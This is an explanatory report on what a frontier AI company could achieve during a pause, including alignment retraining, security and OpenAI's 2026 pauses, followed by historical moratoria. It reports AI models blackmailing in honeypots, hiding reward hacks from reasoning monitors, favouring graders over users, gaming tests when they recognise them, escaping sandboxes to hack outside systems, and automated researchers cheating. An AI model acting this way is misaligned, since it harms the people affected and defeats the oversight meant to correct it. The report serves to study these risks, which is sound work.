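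The researchers then retrained Claude Sonnet 4 in different ways. They measured how often it misbehaved in three honeypots, staged scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives training text in tokens, which are pieces of text a little shorter than a word.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
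| Similar temptations, which the model resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar temptations, which the model resists while discussing its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about zero |

The last result is surprising because the model only advised other people during training, yet its own conduct improved as much as it did after 28 times as much training on near-copies of the test. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the retrained model still misbehaved 19% of the time.

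Training on near-copies of the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice did best on an older version of those audits. Anthropic had used the near-copies to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. A company in a hurry could get nearly the same excellent score from either method, and would need to have kept another test in reserve to learn which one had worked.

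Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit survived a round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. But those tasks were meant to make the model harmless, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the benefit would survive months of training on coding or research.

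The experiments mostly used small and mid-sized models, and the researchers don't fully understand why the methods work. They don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. They also say their audits can't rule out situations in which Opus 4.5 would choose to do something catastrophic.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, which had this fault, in May 2025, and Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the test, about six months later in November. Anthropic was also improving its models in other ways, so a company that had stopped everything else might have been quicker, but six months is longer than most companies' leads.

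### Repairs that do not carry over

*Teaching Claude Why* gives reason to hope that training can carry over to new situations. Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of some training methods carry over and those of others don't. But Lindsey was describing the usual result at a company that already knew about the better methods.

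Researchers also keep finding new faults. A year after the blackmail study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported four more in frontier models working as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling material and coaching whistleblowers. These are case studies, so they show that the faults exist but not how common they are. A pausing company could fix every fault it knows about and later discover more.

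One obvious repair is to delete the bad examples from a model's training data. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), a paper by two Google DeepMind researchers, reports that this often works surprisingly badly. They studied an early-stage version of Google's Gemini that was confused about the date and blackmailed people in the same sort of contrived test. Both habits had largely come from the older "teacher" model that wrote its training examples. The habits went away when the researchers had a different teacher answer a small set of prompts, but stayed when they deleted those prompts instead.

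The researchers had found a fix, but they still didn't know what in the examples passed the habits on. A fix without that knowledge may be good enough for confusion about the date, but it is much less reassuring when a model is about to train its successors, because nobody can predict which other habits it will pass on in the same way.

A better theory of training would help. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, set out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

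Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that more varied safety training made good behaviour spread further. Both findings could be right, because variety may strengthen whatever general strategy scores best in training, which could be honesty or pleasing the scorer. A company that simply adds variety during its pause can't assume it will get honesty.

### Why a good score may mean little

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also shows how a test can stop working. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, its rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. Researchers then found the pattern of internal activity that went with recognising a test, and when they partly suppressed it, the rate rose to about 8%.

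This correction was impressive, and it was quick, since it was part of an audit before the model's release. But the suppression was only partial, so even 8% may be too low. A company would also need to suspect that the first result was wrong, which is harder when a deadline is close and everybody wanted that result.

In October 2026, Google described a different way to be fooled. While developing its Gemini 4 models, it had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning, the notes a model makes as it works through a problem. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the penalty's effect from a small training run that was not part of any released model.

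Cheating-related words in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent over the run. But features of the answers that usually go with cheating became 26% more common, and the share of cheats that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% reflects the number of cheats, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model never mentioned rose from 11 to about 46. A team that only searched the model's reasoning for signs of cheating would have reported a large drop in cheating.

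In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty taught the model not to mention them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A model may also learn to please whoever scores it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, published in July 2026 by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one training run, which included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then looked at which it followed. Later versions were more likely to follow the grader.

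The beliefs were artificial, and safety training might have weakened the effect. But safety tests are also graded, so a model that has learned to work out what graders want could pass one and still treat its users differently. These results suggest that more training of this kind makes that more likely.

Reading a model's written reasoning is the quickest check researchers have, and it is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead, but the methods for doing so are less mature. A company that pauses with a stronger model may therefore need longer to check it than it needed for the last one.

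### How far AI labour shortens the work

AI agents can already do some alignment research by themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open problem of how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. The agents did better than human researchers.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes the broadest test so far. It covers ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Five AI agents worked on one fault at a time for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a fix, trained a small model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know there was a further test.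 The researchers threw out any fix that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten faults, the model given the top-scoring cure did better on the hidden test than the untreated model. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on the tests they worked towards. Cures also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, a weakness that Kutasov and colleagues also found.

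Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose fixes. On deception, the human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents closed 85%. The comparison favors the agents because the humans had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The agents' best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

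The agents' speed and cost are harder to dismiss. They first beat the best human idea within hours, and each costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips used for training. Running five agents for 48 hours therefore costs about $960, roughly what the study paid a human researcher for six and a half hours.

Anthropic then tried the method on a much larger model. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours they tried more than 50 fixes and closed 65% of the safety gap with just over 2,000 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72%, so the agents got about nine-tenths of the way to Anthropic's own result.

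If this holds up, a pausing company could get through many rounds of repair in a few weeks. But both versions still fell well short of a perfect score, and Anthropic did not test whether the gains would last through much further training. It also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work in the wider study. Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most of the cheating because these agents still tend to reveal it in their reasoning, which later models may not do.

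OpenAI's figures cover a wider range of research. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models.

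These figures imply a smaller speed-up than they might seem to. If agents took over 46% of a project's work and used none of the researchers' time, people would still have to do the other 54%, so the project would go at most 1.9 times as fast. To reach the threefold speed-up in Greenblatt and Larsen's alignment roadmap this way, agents would have to take over two-thirds of the work.

The agents' weakest skill limits the speed-up most. If a project were half monitoring and half serving code, agents with OpenAI's success rates would leave 48% of it for people, and nearly four-fifths of that remainder would be serving code. This calculation leaves out the help agents give on tasks they can't finish, which would raise the speed-up, and the time people spend checking the agents' work, which would lower it. Google reported in October that AI was automating some components of its AI research but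 had not significantly accelerated the research as a whole.

People are likely to be left with the alignment work that nobody can score. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The ten faults in the agents' study all involve tasks of the checkable kind. Chen and colleagues chose them partly because public tests already existed, and point out that many other alignment problems are much harder to supervise.

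*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents could produce a convincing but mistaken case for a model's safety even if none of them meant to deceive anyone. Each of their studies may contain an error that people can't see. These errors won't cancel out, because the agents share the same training and their studies share the same assumptions, so agreement among a thousand agents is not much stronger evidence than the conclusion of one. The agents in Anthropic's study did tend to think alike. For sycophancy, 98% of the fixes they proposed used the same published technique. That technique was probably a good one, but the agents might agree just as readily on a bad one.

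Human researchers share assumptions too, but they work slowly enough for others to object.

### Security has a clearer finish line

A company can more easily judge how much security is enough if it plans for particular attackers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, takes this approach to protecting weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It sets out five levels of protection.

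| Level | Attackers the company should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and the company's own insiders |
| 4 | The most capable states, in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

RAND thought a company could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if it made them a priority. They include keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. Nobody could achieve level five in 2024, and RAND expected that doing so would take years of investment and help from national security agencies. AI agents may since have shortened the software work, but they can't do much to speed up designing special hardware, constructing a secure building or vetting staff.

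A pause makes some of this easier, because the company doesn't have to sell access to the model it is studying. One of RAND's ideas for stopping the strongest attackers is to physically limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights take up a terabyte, a thief could copy them in 12 days through a link that carries a megabyte a second, which might be enough to serve many customers. A small research team could work with ten kilobytes a second, and at that speed copying the weights would take more than three years, longer than any likely pause. The limit would not stop an insider from walking out with a disk, but a company could set it up quickly.

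Protection against misuse has also improved within months. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a system to find jailbreaks in the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders whom Anthropic rewards for finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October, seven and a half months later and almost three months early. Anthropic judged this itself by comparing the system's findings with those of outsiders who attacked its biological weapons filters between April and September.

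Incidents in the summer of 2026 show how much security and alignment problems can differ. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times during security tests. A faulty setting in an outside firm's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes the company had already made.

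Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. It had described both tendencies in reports on earlier models, so they had outlasted at least one generation even though Anthropic knew about them. By contrast, a company can correct a faulty setting in an afternoon, and OpenAI built new safeguards within weeks while it was paused.

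### What a company can finish before its lead runs out

In two to six months, a company can expect to fix most of the faults it can measure, as long as it has several different tests for each fault and keeps some of those tests out of training. AI agents now do this work so quickly that much of it should happen before the pause starts. Within weeks, the company can also restrict access to the weights, slow the links to the outside world and check its test environments.

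It is less clear whether a pause would give a company enough time to fix a fault that nobody understands yet. If finding the cause and fixing it takes about six months, as it did with blackmail, a company with a long lead has time to do this once, but a company with a seven-week lead doesn't. AI agents would shorten the experiments, but someone would still have to notice when a result is suspiciously good and think of a way to check it.

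Some work almost certainly won't fit into a pause of a few months. Level-five security probably won't, unless the company started years earlier, and neither will a full understanding of how a model works. Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from that aim over the past year, towards research that could improve safety either immediately or within six to 18 months. Even six months would use up a generous lead. Learning whether to trust a model's judgement on questions without checkable answers may take longer still, and no study has done it yet.

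This pattern makes an extension more attractive than it would be if every month of research were equally valuable. Once the company has made the measurable repairs, a senior researcher who spends a week with a foreign government gives up a week of slow work that the company was unlikely to finish in time anyway. The same absence could set research back further in the first weeks of the pause, which is a reason to delay diplomacy, but negotiations need to start early. The company can avoid most of this conflict if its agents begin the repairs before the pause, freeing its senior researchers to talk to governments from the first week.

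## What OpenAI did with its two pauses in 2026

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are the closest yet to a real frontier pause. The company stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer, then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days in the autumn. It spent the time mainly on security and monitoring. It made most of its public appeals to rivals and governments between the pauses or after them.

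### The first pause

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability, and relied on isolation controls to keep them off the internet. The models got past the controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services.

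OpenAI began treating this as a security incident on 5 July, a day after one of its internal services failed, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

The company immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers in any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each kind of job before letting it resume.

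OpenAI had a separate worry about Astra, a model still in development. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. The framework sets out dangerous abilities to watch for and what the company will do when they appear. A model at the Critical level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

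OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold. The company had started to slow down more than three weeks before it was sure. A surgical pause would require the same caution, although hacking ability is probably easier to test for than the ability to take over a company's research.

OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release while it strengthened its research computers and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, but smaller runs, other research and customer products continued.

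Many jobs involving Astra were also waiting to move to more secure computers. OpenAI put safety and alignment jobs at the front of the queue, but alignment researchers can't run experiments on a model while it is switched off. Security work can therefore delay alignment work in the short term, even though a pausing company needs both.

### The second pause

An incident on 20 September tested the new safeguards. An agent in training gained limited internet access through a faulty setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job, 日本時事新聞 reported.

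OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It investigated the cause and added blocks at two independent layers, so that a single faulty setting could no longer let a model out.

The August work had clearly improved monitoring, since in July OpenAI had started its security response only after a service failed. But OpenAI's containment had failed again, about a month after it described its new network controls. Its response was also slow by its own August rules, if they covered this case. Under those rules, staff were supposed to pause the activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. OpenAI took about five times that long.

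The company also had its strongest models attack the rebuilt research environment. They found more ways to break out, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October. OpenAI said the same day that it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

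It is much better for a company to find such holes through its own tests than through an incident. But the results also make it seem less likely that a company can ever finish its security work. Each new model may be better at breaking out than the last, so controls that hold one model may not hold the next.

### What OpenAI finished and what it only began

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards. The overview divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff, and release to the public. The table shows the state of the main projects at about that time.

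| Project | Progress by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | Covers every frontier model that runs in research, and all staff use with tools |
| Isolation | Frontier training runs without a connection to the live internet |
| Central halt | Stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order |
| Safety reviews | A model must pass one before staff use it in their ordinary work, and another before public release |
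| Safety cases | OpenAI has published early guidelines and is working on a full framework |
| Alignment training | OpenAI applies it at more stages of training, but does not yet rely on it alone |

Before July, OpenAI monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run that used tools. The new system starts with detectors that need little computing power and examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which review the model's actions and any reasoning it wrote down. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system alerts staff.

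According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the central halt of the same name connects to every research job that runs a model, and all model output stops if the halt itself fails. The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to stop a job, so a slow decision still delays the halt. Jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects the kind of failure that happened in September, in which a model reached the internet.

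Safety cases are much less advanced. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to operate. Aviation and nuclear power use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September during the second pause, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

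Alignment research had made some progress, though probably not because of the pauses. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that Astra was significantly better aligned than the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and credited advances that researchers had been working on for a long time. He also wrote that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations, and that people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

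In August, OpenAI listed several kinds of alignment work that it was extending to more of the training process, such as training models to be honest about their actions and improving the systems that score their behaviour. Three months later, 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI still believed current research didn't allow it to rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during training. OpenAI therefore keeps models contained while it trains them.

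Isolating a model becomes less practical once people want to use it. When OpenAI's staff use a new model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on alignment, monitoring and filters. Its most complete safeguards therefore apply at the stage when a model can do the least outside its test environment. A handoff would require giving AI systems at least as much access as the models its staff use now, so the company would depend heavily on the alignment research it has only begun.

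### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said in August that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But Fortune reported in September that the number of experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August, around the time OpenAI announced the first pause. The figure doesn't separate small experiments from large ones, or safety work from other research. Still, it suggests that a company can stop some of its most important training while most of its researchers keep working.

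The safeguards may eventually take more capacity from OpenAI than the pauses did. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors, though this varies a lot. With a fixed number of chips, a company that added monitoring would have about 83% of its former capacity for running those models, and would lose the equivalent of two weeks of that work every 12 weeks. Unless OpenAI can reduce the computing power that monitoring needs, it will in effect repeat part of its August pause every three months. Rivals that skip the monitoring keep that capacity, so OpenAI would benefit from rules that required every company to do it.

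### The appeal to rivals and governments

On 6 September, between the two pauses, Pachocki published his essay. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had "shared safety bars", conditions they must meet before continuing. He wanted these bars to become widely mandatory and suggested that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. He also called on governments to make international coordination on AI a top priority.

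Pachocki promised that OpenAI would hold back on its own when necessary, but argued that this wouldn't be enough. He said the company was still directing its research towards AI that improves itself because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier, although he doesn't think the field as a whole should greatly speed up such research. A rival could reasonably conclude that OpenAI is asking everyone to slow down but doesn't intend to fall behind.

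A better reason he gave for continuing to train smarter models is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI. He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The argument makes a long pause harder to justify if other developers are still advancing, since the pausing company would also lose some of its ability to defend against their models.

OpenAI's requests slowly became more specific over the autumn. On 21 September, a day after the second pause began, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common ways to measure AI systems and report incidents. By mid-October its chief executive, Sam Altman, had taken employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed for pacing AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The newsletter expected that OpenAI would find it hard to get all the frontier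 developers to agree. In a policy paper that month, OpenAI backed combining joint action by companies with government intervention, and promised concrete proposals "soon".

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human abilities, and raise those limits as safety improves. At each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further.

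The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to tell when a check is due, and it decided to publish how its own models' scores had changed. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be or what evidence would be enough to pass the check.

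A rival that doesn't know the limit can't tell whether it would have to stop next month or in three years. Perplexity is also an indirect measure, because a model can become more dangerous through reinforcement learning without becoming much better at predicting text. However, OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests.

### How rivals answered

In August, days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic's own temporary halt to some training became public only later.

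Anthropic had also committed to pausing if its models reached certain abilities, but it softened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI acted on its own advance commitment the same year. Given this mixed record, a company's promise to pause is only moderately good evidence of what it will do six months later.

By August, all the frontier AI companies had come to favour the milder word "pacing" and had joined the Pacing the Frontier appeal, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But the appeal did not commit anyone to stopping. On 30 November, OpenAI was still trying to persuade other developers to agree on limits, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

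By then 15 weeks had passed since OpenAI announced its first pause, about twice the seven weeks that the leading model has typically stayed in front. If OpenAI had stayed paused while it waited for an agreement, its lead might well have run out first. But OpenAI spent most of those weeks making a general appeal and proposed a system of limits only at the end. A company that proposed a draft agreement on the first day might get an answer sooner.

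### Doubts about OpenAI's motives

A sceptic could see the pauses as publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and saying that a model is almost too powerful to train also advertises it. OpenAI's explanations also weren't entirely consistent. In its August post, OpenAI named the Hugging Face incident as one of two reasons for slowing down, but it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

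Another suspicion is that OpenAI was short of computing power. A company that didn't have enough chips for its largest training run, or needed them to serve customers, might prefer to say that it had delayed the run for safety.

The publicity explanation doesn't fit the July incident well, because OpenAI had to admit that it lost control of its models and that they hacked another company. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigations. It is also unclear whether alarm helps sell shares, since Axios cited a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive to talk less about AI's dangers.

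A company whose only problem was a chip shortage would have little reason to introduce monitoring that uses so many more chips. The framework that required OpenAI to act on a Critical model also dates from 2023, long before Astra. This does not prove that safety was the only reason for holding back the largest run. A chip shortage could have made the decision easier, as could knowing that products and most research would continue.

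OpenAI paused only some of its work, and only for a few weeks, so the pauses are a weak test of whether other developers would respond if a leading company stopped for months.

### What a few weeks can show about months

OpenAI's experience shows that a large company can stop its most advanced training, build useful safeguards and then restart. People already knew roughly what to build. They could cut a network connection, extend a monitoring system or write a new rule, then test whether the change worked. Two weeks of pause were enough to start the security work but not to finish it. September's incident came after August's repairs, and OpenAI did not describe Control Room and its full system of reviews until November.

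The pauses provide much less evidence about alignment. OpenAI spent them on more urgent problems, rather than having all its alignment researchers spend several months trying to make a single model trustworthy. The pauses are therefore consistent with both optimism and pessimism about a longer research pause.

The pauses were also too short to put serious pressure on the company's leaders. Altman and his colleagues did not have to choose between staying paused and losing the lead, and their willingness to stop for 11 days is weak evidence of how they would choose.

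OpenAI might be better prepared for a longer pause, because it wouldn't have to build its monitoring, isolation and central halt from scratch. Its engineers would still need to strengthen them for a new model, but the company could spend more of the first weeks on alignment research. A company that has never done this work would probably spend the start of its pause much as OpenAI did, and with a seven-week lead it might have little time for anything else.

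## How quickly past moratoria and arms agreements came, and how long they held

In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators took 11 days to agree on a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. By the end of November 2026, by contrast, OpenAI had gone 15 weeks without getting its rivals to accept any limits. But the three governments had already been arguing about a test ban for years, and most fast agreements had a similarly slow start. A pausing company's chance of winning an extension before its lead runs out therefore depends heavily on how much groundwork has already been done.

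### Pauses that researchers agreed among themselves

The closest parallel to a pause by a leading AI company comes from molecular biology. By the early 1970s biologists could splice genes from one species into another, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some feared they might create a germ that resisted antibiotics or caused cancer. On 26 July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to stop some of this work until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Many scientists protested, but the pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

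The letter asked for a halt to only two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the first as giving bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and the second as joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on.

Biologists used the pause to write rules. In February 1975, seven months after the letter, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume work under strict conditions. In July 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines that required stricter precautions for riskier experiments. Some experiments had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

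The scientists still didn't know how dangerous the work was. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) quotes the biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who remembered wondering how anyone could find out without taking some risk by experimenting. Alignment researchers have the same problem with a model that may be scheming. The biologists dealt with it by building barriers that would work even if the microbes turned out to be harmful. An AI company can do this during training, but a handoff means removing many of the barriers.

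No inspectors checked whether biologists had stopped. A scientist gains little from an experiment that can't be published, and the NIH, which funded most of this research, could withhold its money. An AI company can profit from a secret training run, so it has much more reason to cheat than the biologists did.

The pause also took longer to arrange than its dates suggest. Leading biologists had been discussing the problem for three years by the time the letter appeared. In June 1971 a colleague objected to one of Berg's planned experiments, and Berg put it off. That summer about 80 people at a meeting in Sicily informally discussed the hazards of genetic engineering, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. A first safety conference followed in January 1973.

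The early fears were greatly overstated, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) write in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, and the NIH later loosened many of its rules. Still, the National Library of Medicine credits the caution of the scientists who raised the alarm with calming the public. But Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during much of the dispute, describes five years of angry hearings, draft laws and attempts to stop the research through the courts. None of the proposed laws passed, so the scientists kept control of the rules, though they had to defend that control for years.

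Influenza researchers tried something similar in 2012. Teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work on 20 January, during a public row over whether to publish the details.

The pause lasted 369 days because governments and the World Health Organization needed more time to discuss the risks and decide what precautions to require. The researchers ended it on 23 January 2013 for laboratories in countries that had settled their rules. Laboratories with American funding had to wait longer. Extending the pause was fairly easy because the main competitors had all stopped, so none of them fell behind the others by waiting.

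In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous. It didn't resume funding them until December 2017. Governments don't fund most frontier AI research, so they would need other powers to pause it, such as the export controls that the United States used against Anthropic in 2026.

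One researcher can break a voluntary pause. In 2015 prominent biologists urged colleagues not to create babies with edited genes. *Trust in Science* notes that events closely followed those of the 1970s, with informal discussions, a published appeal and then a large conference. But in November 2018, less than four years after the appeal, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited.

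No leading AI company paused in response to the 2023 open letter on AI, though more than 30,000 people eventually signed it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published the letter that March. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if they didn't.

In the letters of 1974 and 2012, the signatories mostly promised to stop their own experiments. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered gene cloning, signed Berg's 1974 letter. Most signatories of the 2023 letter asked others to stop, and one of the best known, Elon Musk, announced a new AI company four months later. A pausing company is in a better position than the 2023 campaigners because it has already stopped, but it still needs its rivals to make the same promise.

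### Agreements between states

How quickly states seem to have reached an agreement depends on the starting point. The table gives the time from both the first prominent call for action and the start of the talks that succeeded.

| Agreement | From first call | From start of final talks | Main way of checking | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 14 months | 12 weeks | Each side's own intelligence | Almost 15 years |
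| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | 4½ years | 10 weeks | Each side's own instruments | 34 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 9 years | 11 days | Each side's own instruments | Still in force |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years | 9 months | Reports on production and trade | Still in force |
| New START, 2010 | About 5 years | 12 months | Inspections, shared data and satellites | 12 years until Russia suspended it |
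| Interim Iran deal, 2013 | 10 years | 2 months | International inspectors | 2 years, until the full deal replaced it |
| Full Iran deal, 2015 | Almost 12 years | 20 months | International inspectors | 28 months until the United States left |

The Washington Naval Treaty was something like a frontier pause for battleships. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building them for ten years, with a few exceptions. The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 large American warships, built or under construction, and told the other naval powers what they should scrap in return. This gave them a specific proposal to negotiate over from the first day.

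The nuclear test moratorium is the closest example of rivals matching each other's pause without a treaty. In April 1954, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. In August 1958, after Western and Soviet scientists had studied how to detect explosions, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. The United States and Britain stopped at the end of October, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in early November.

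All three had just finished a series of tests, so they gave up little at first. They then kept extending the moratorium informally while they argued over a treaty. The talks stalled largely because new American data suggested that underground tests were harder to detect than the scientists had thought.

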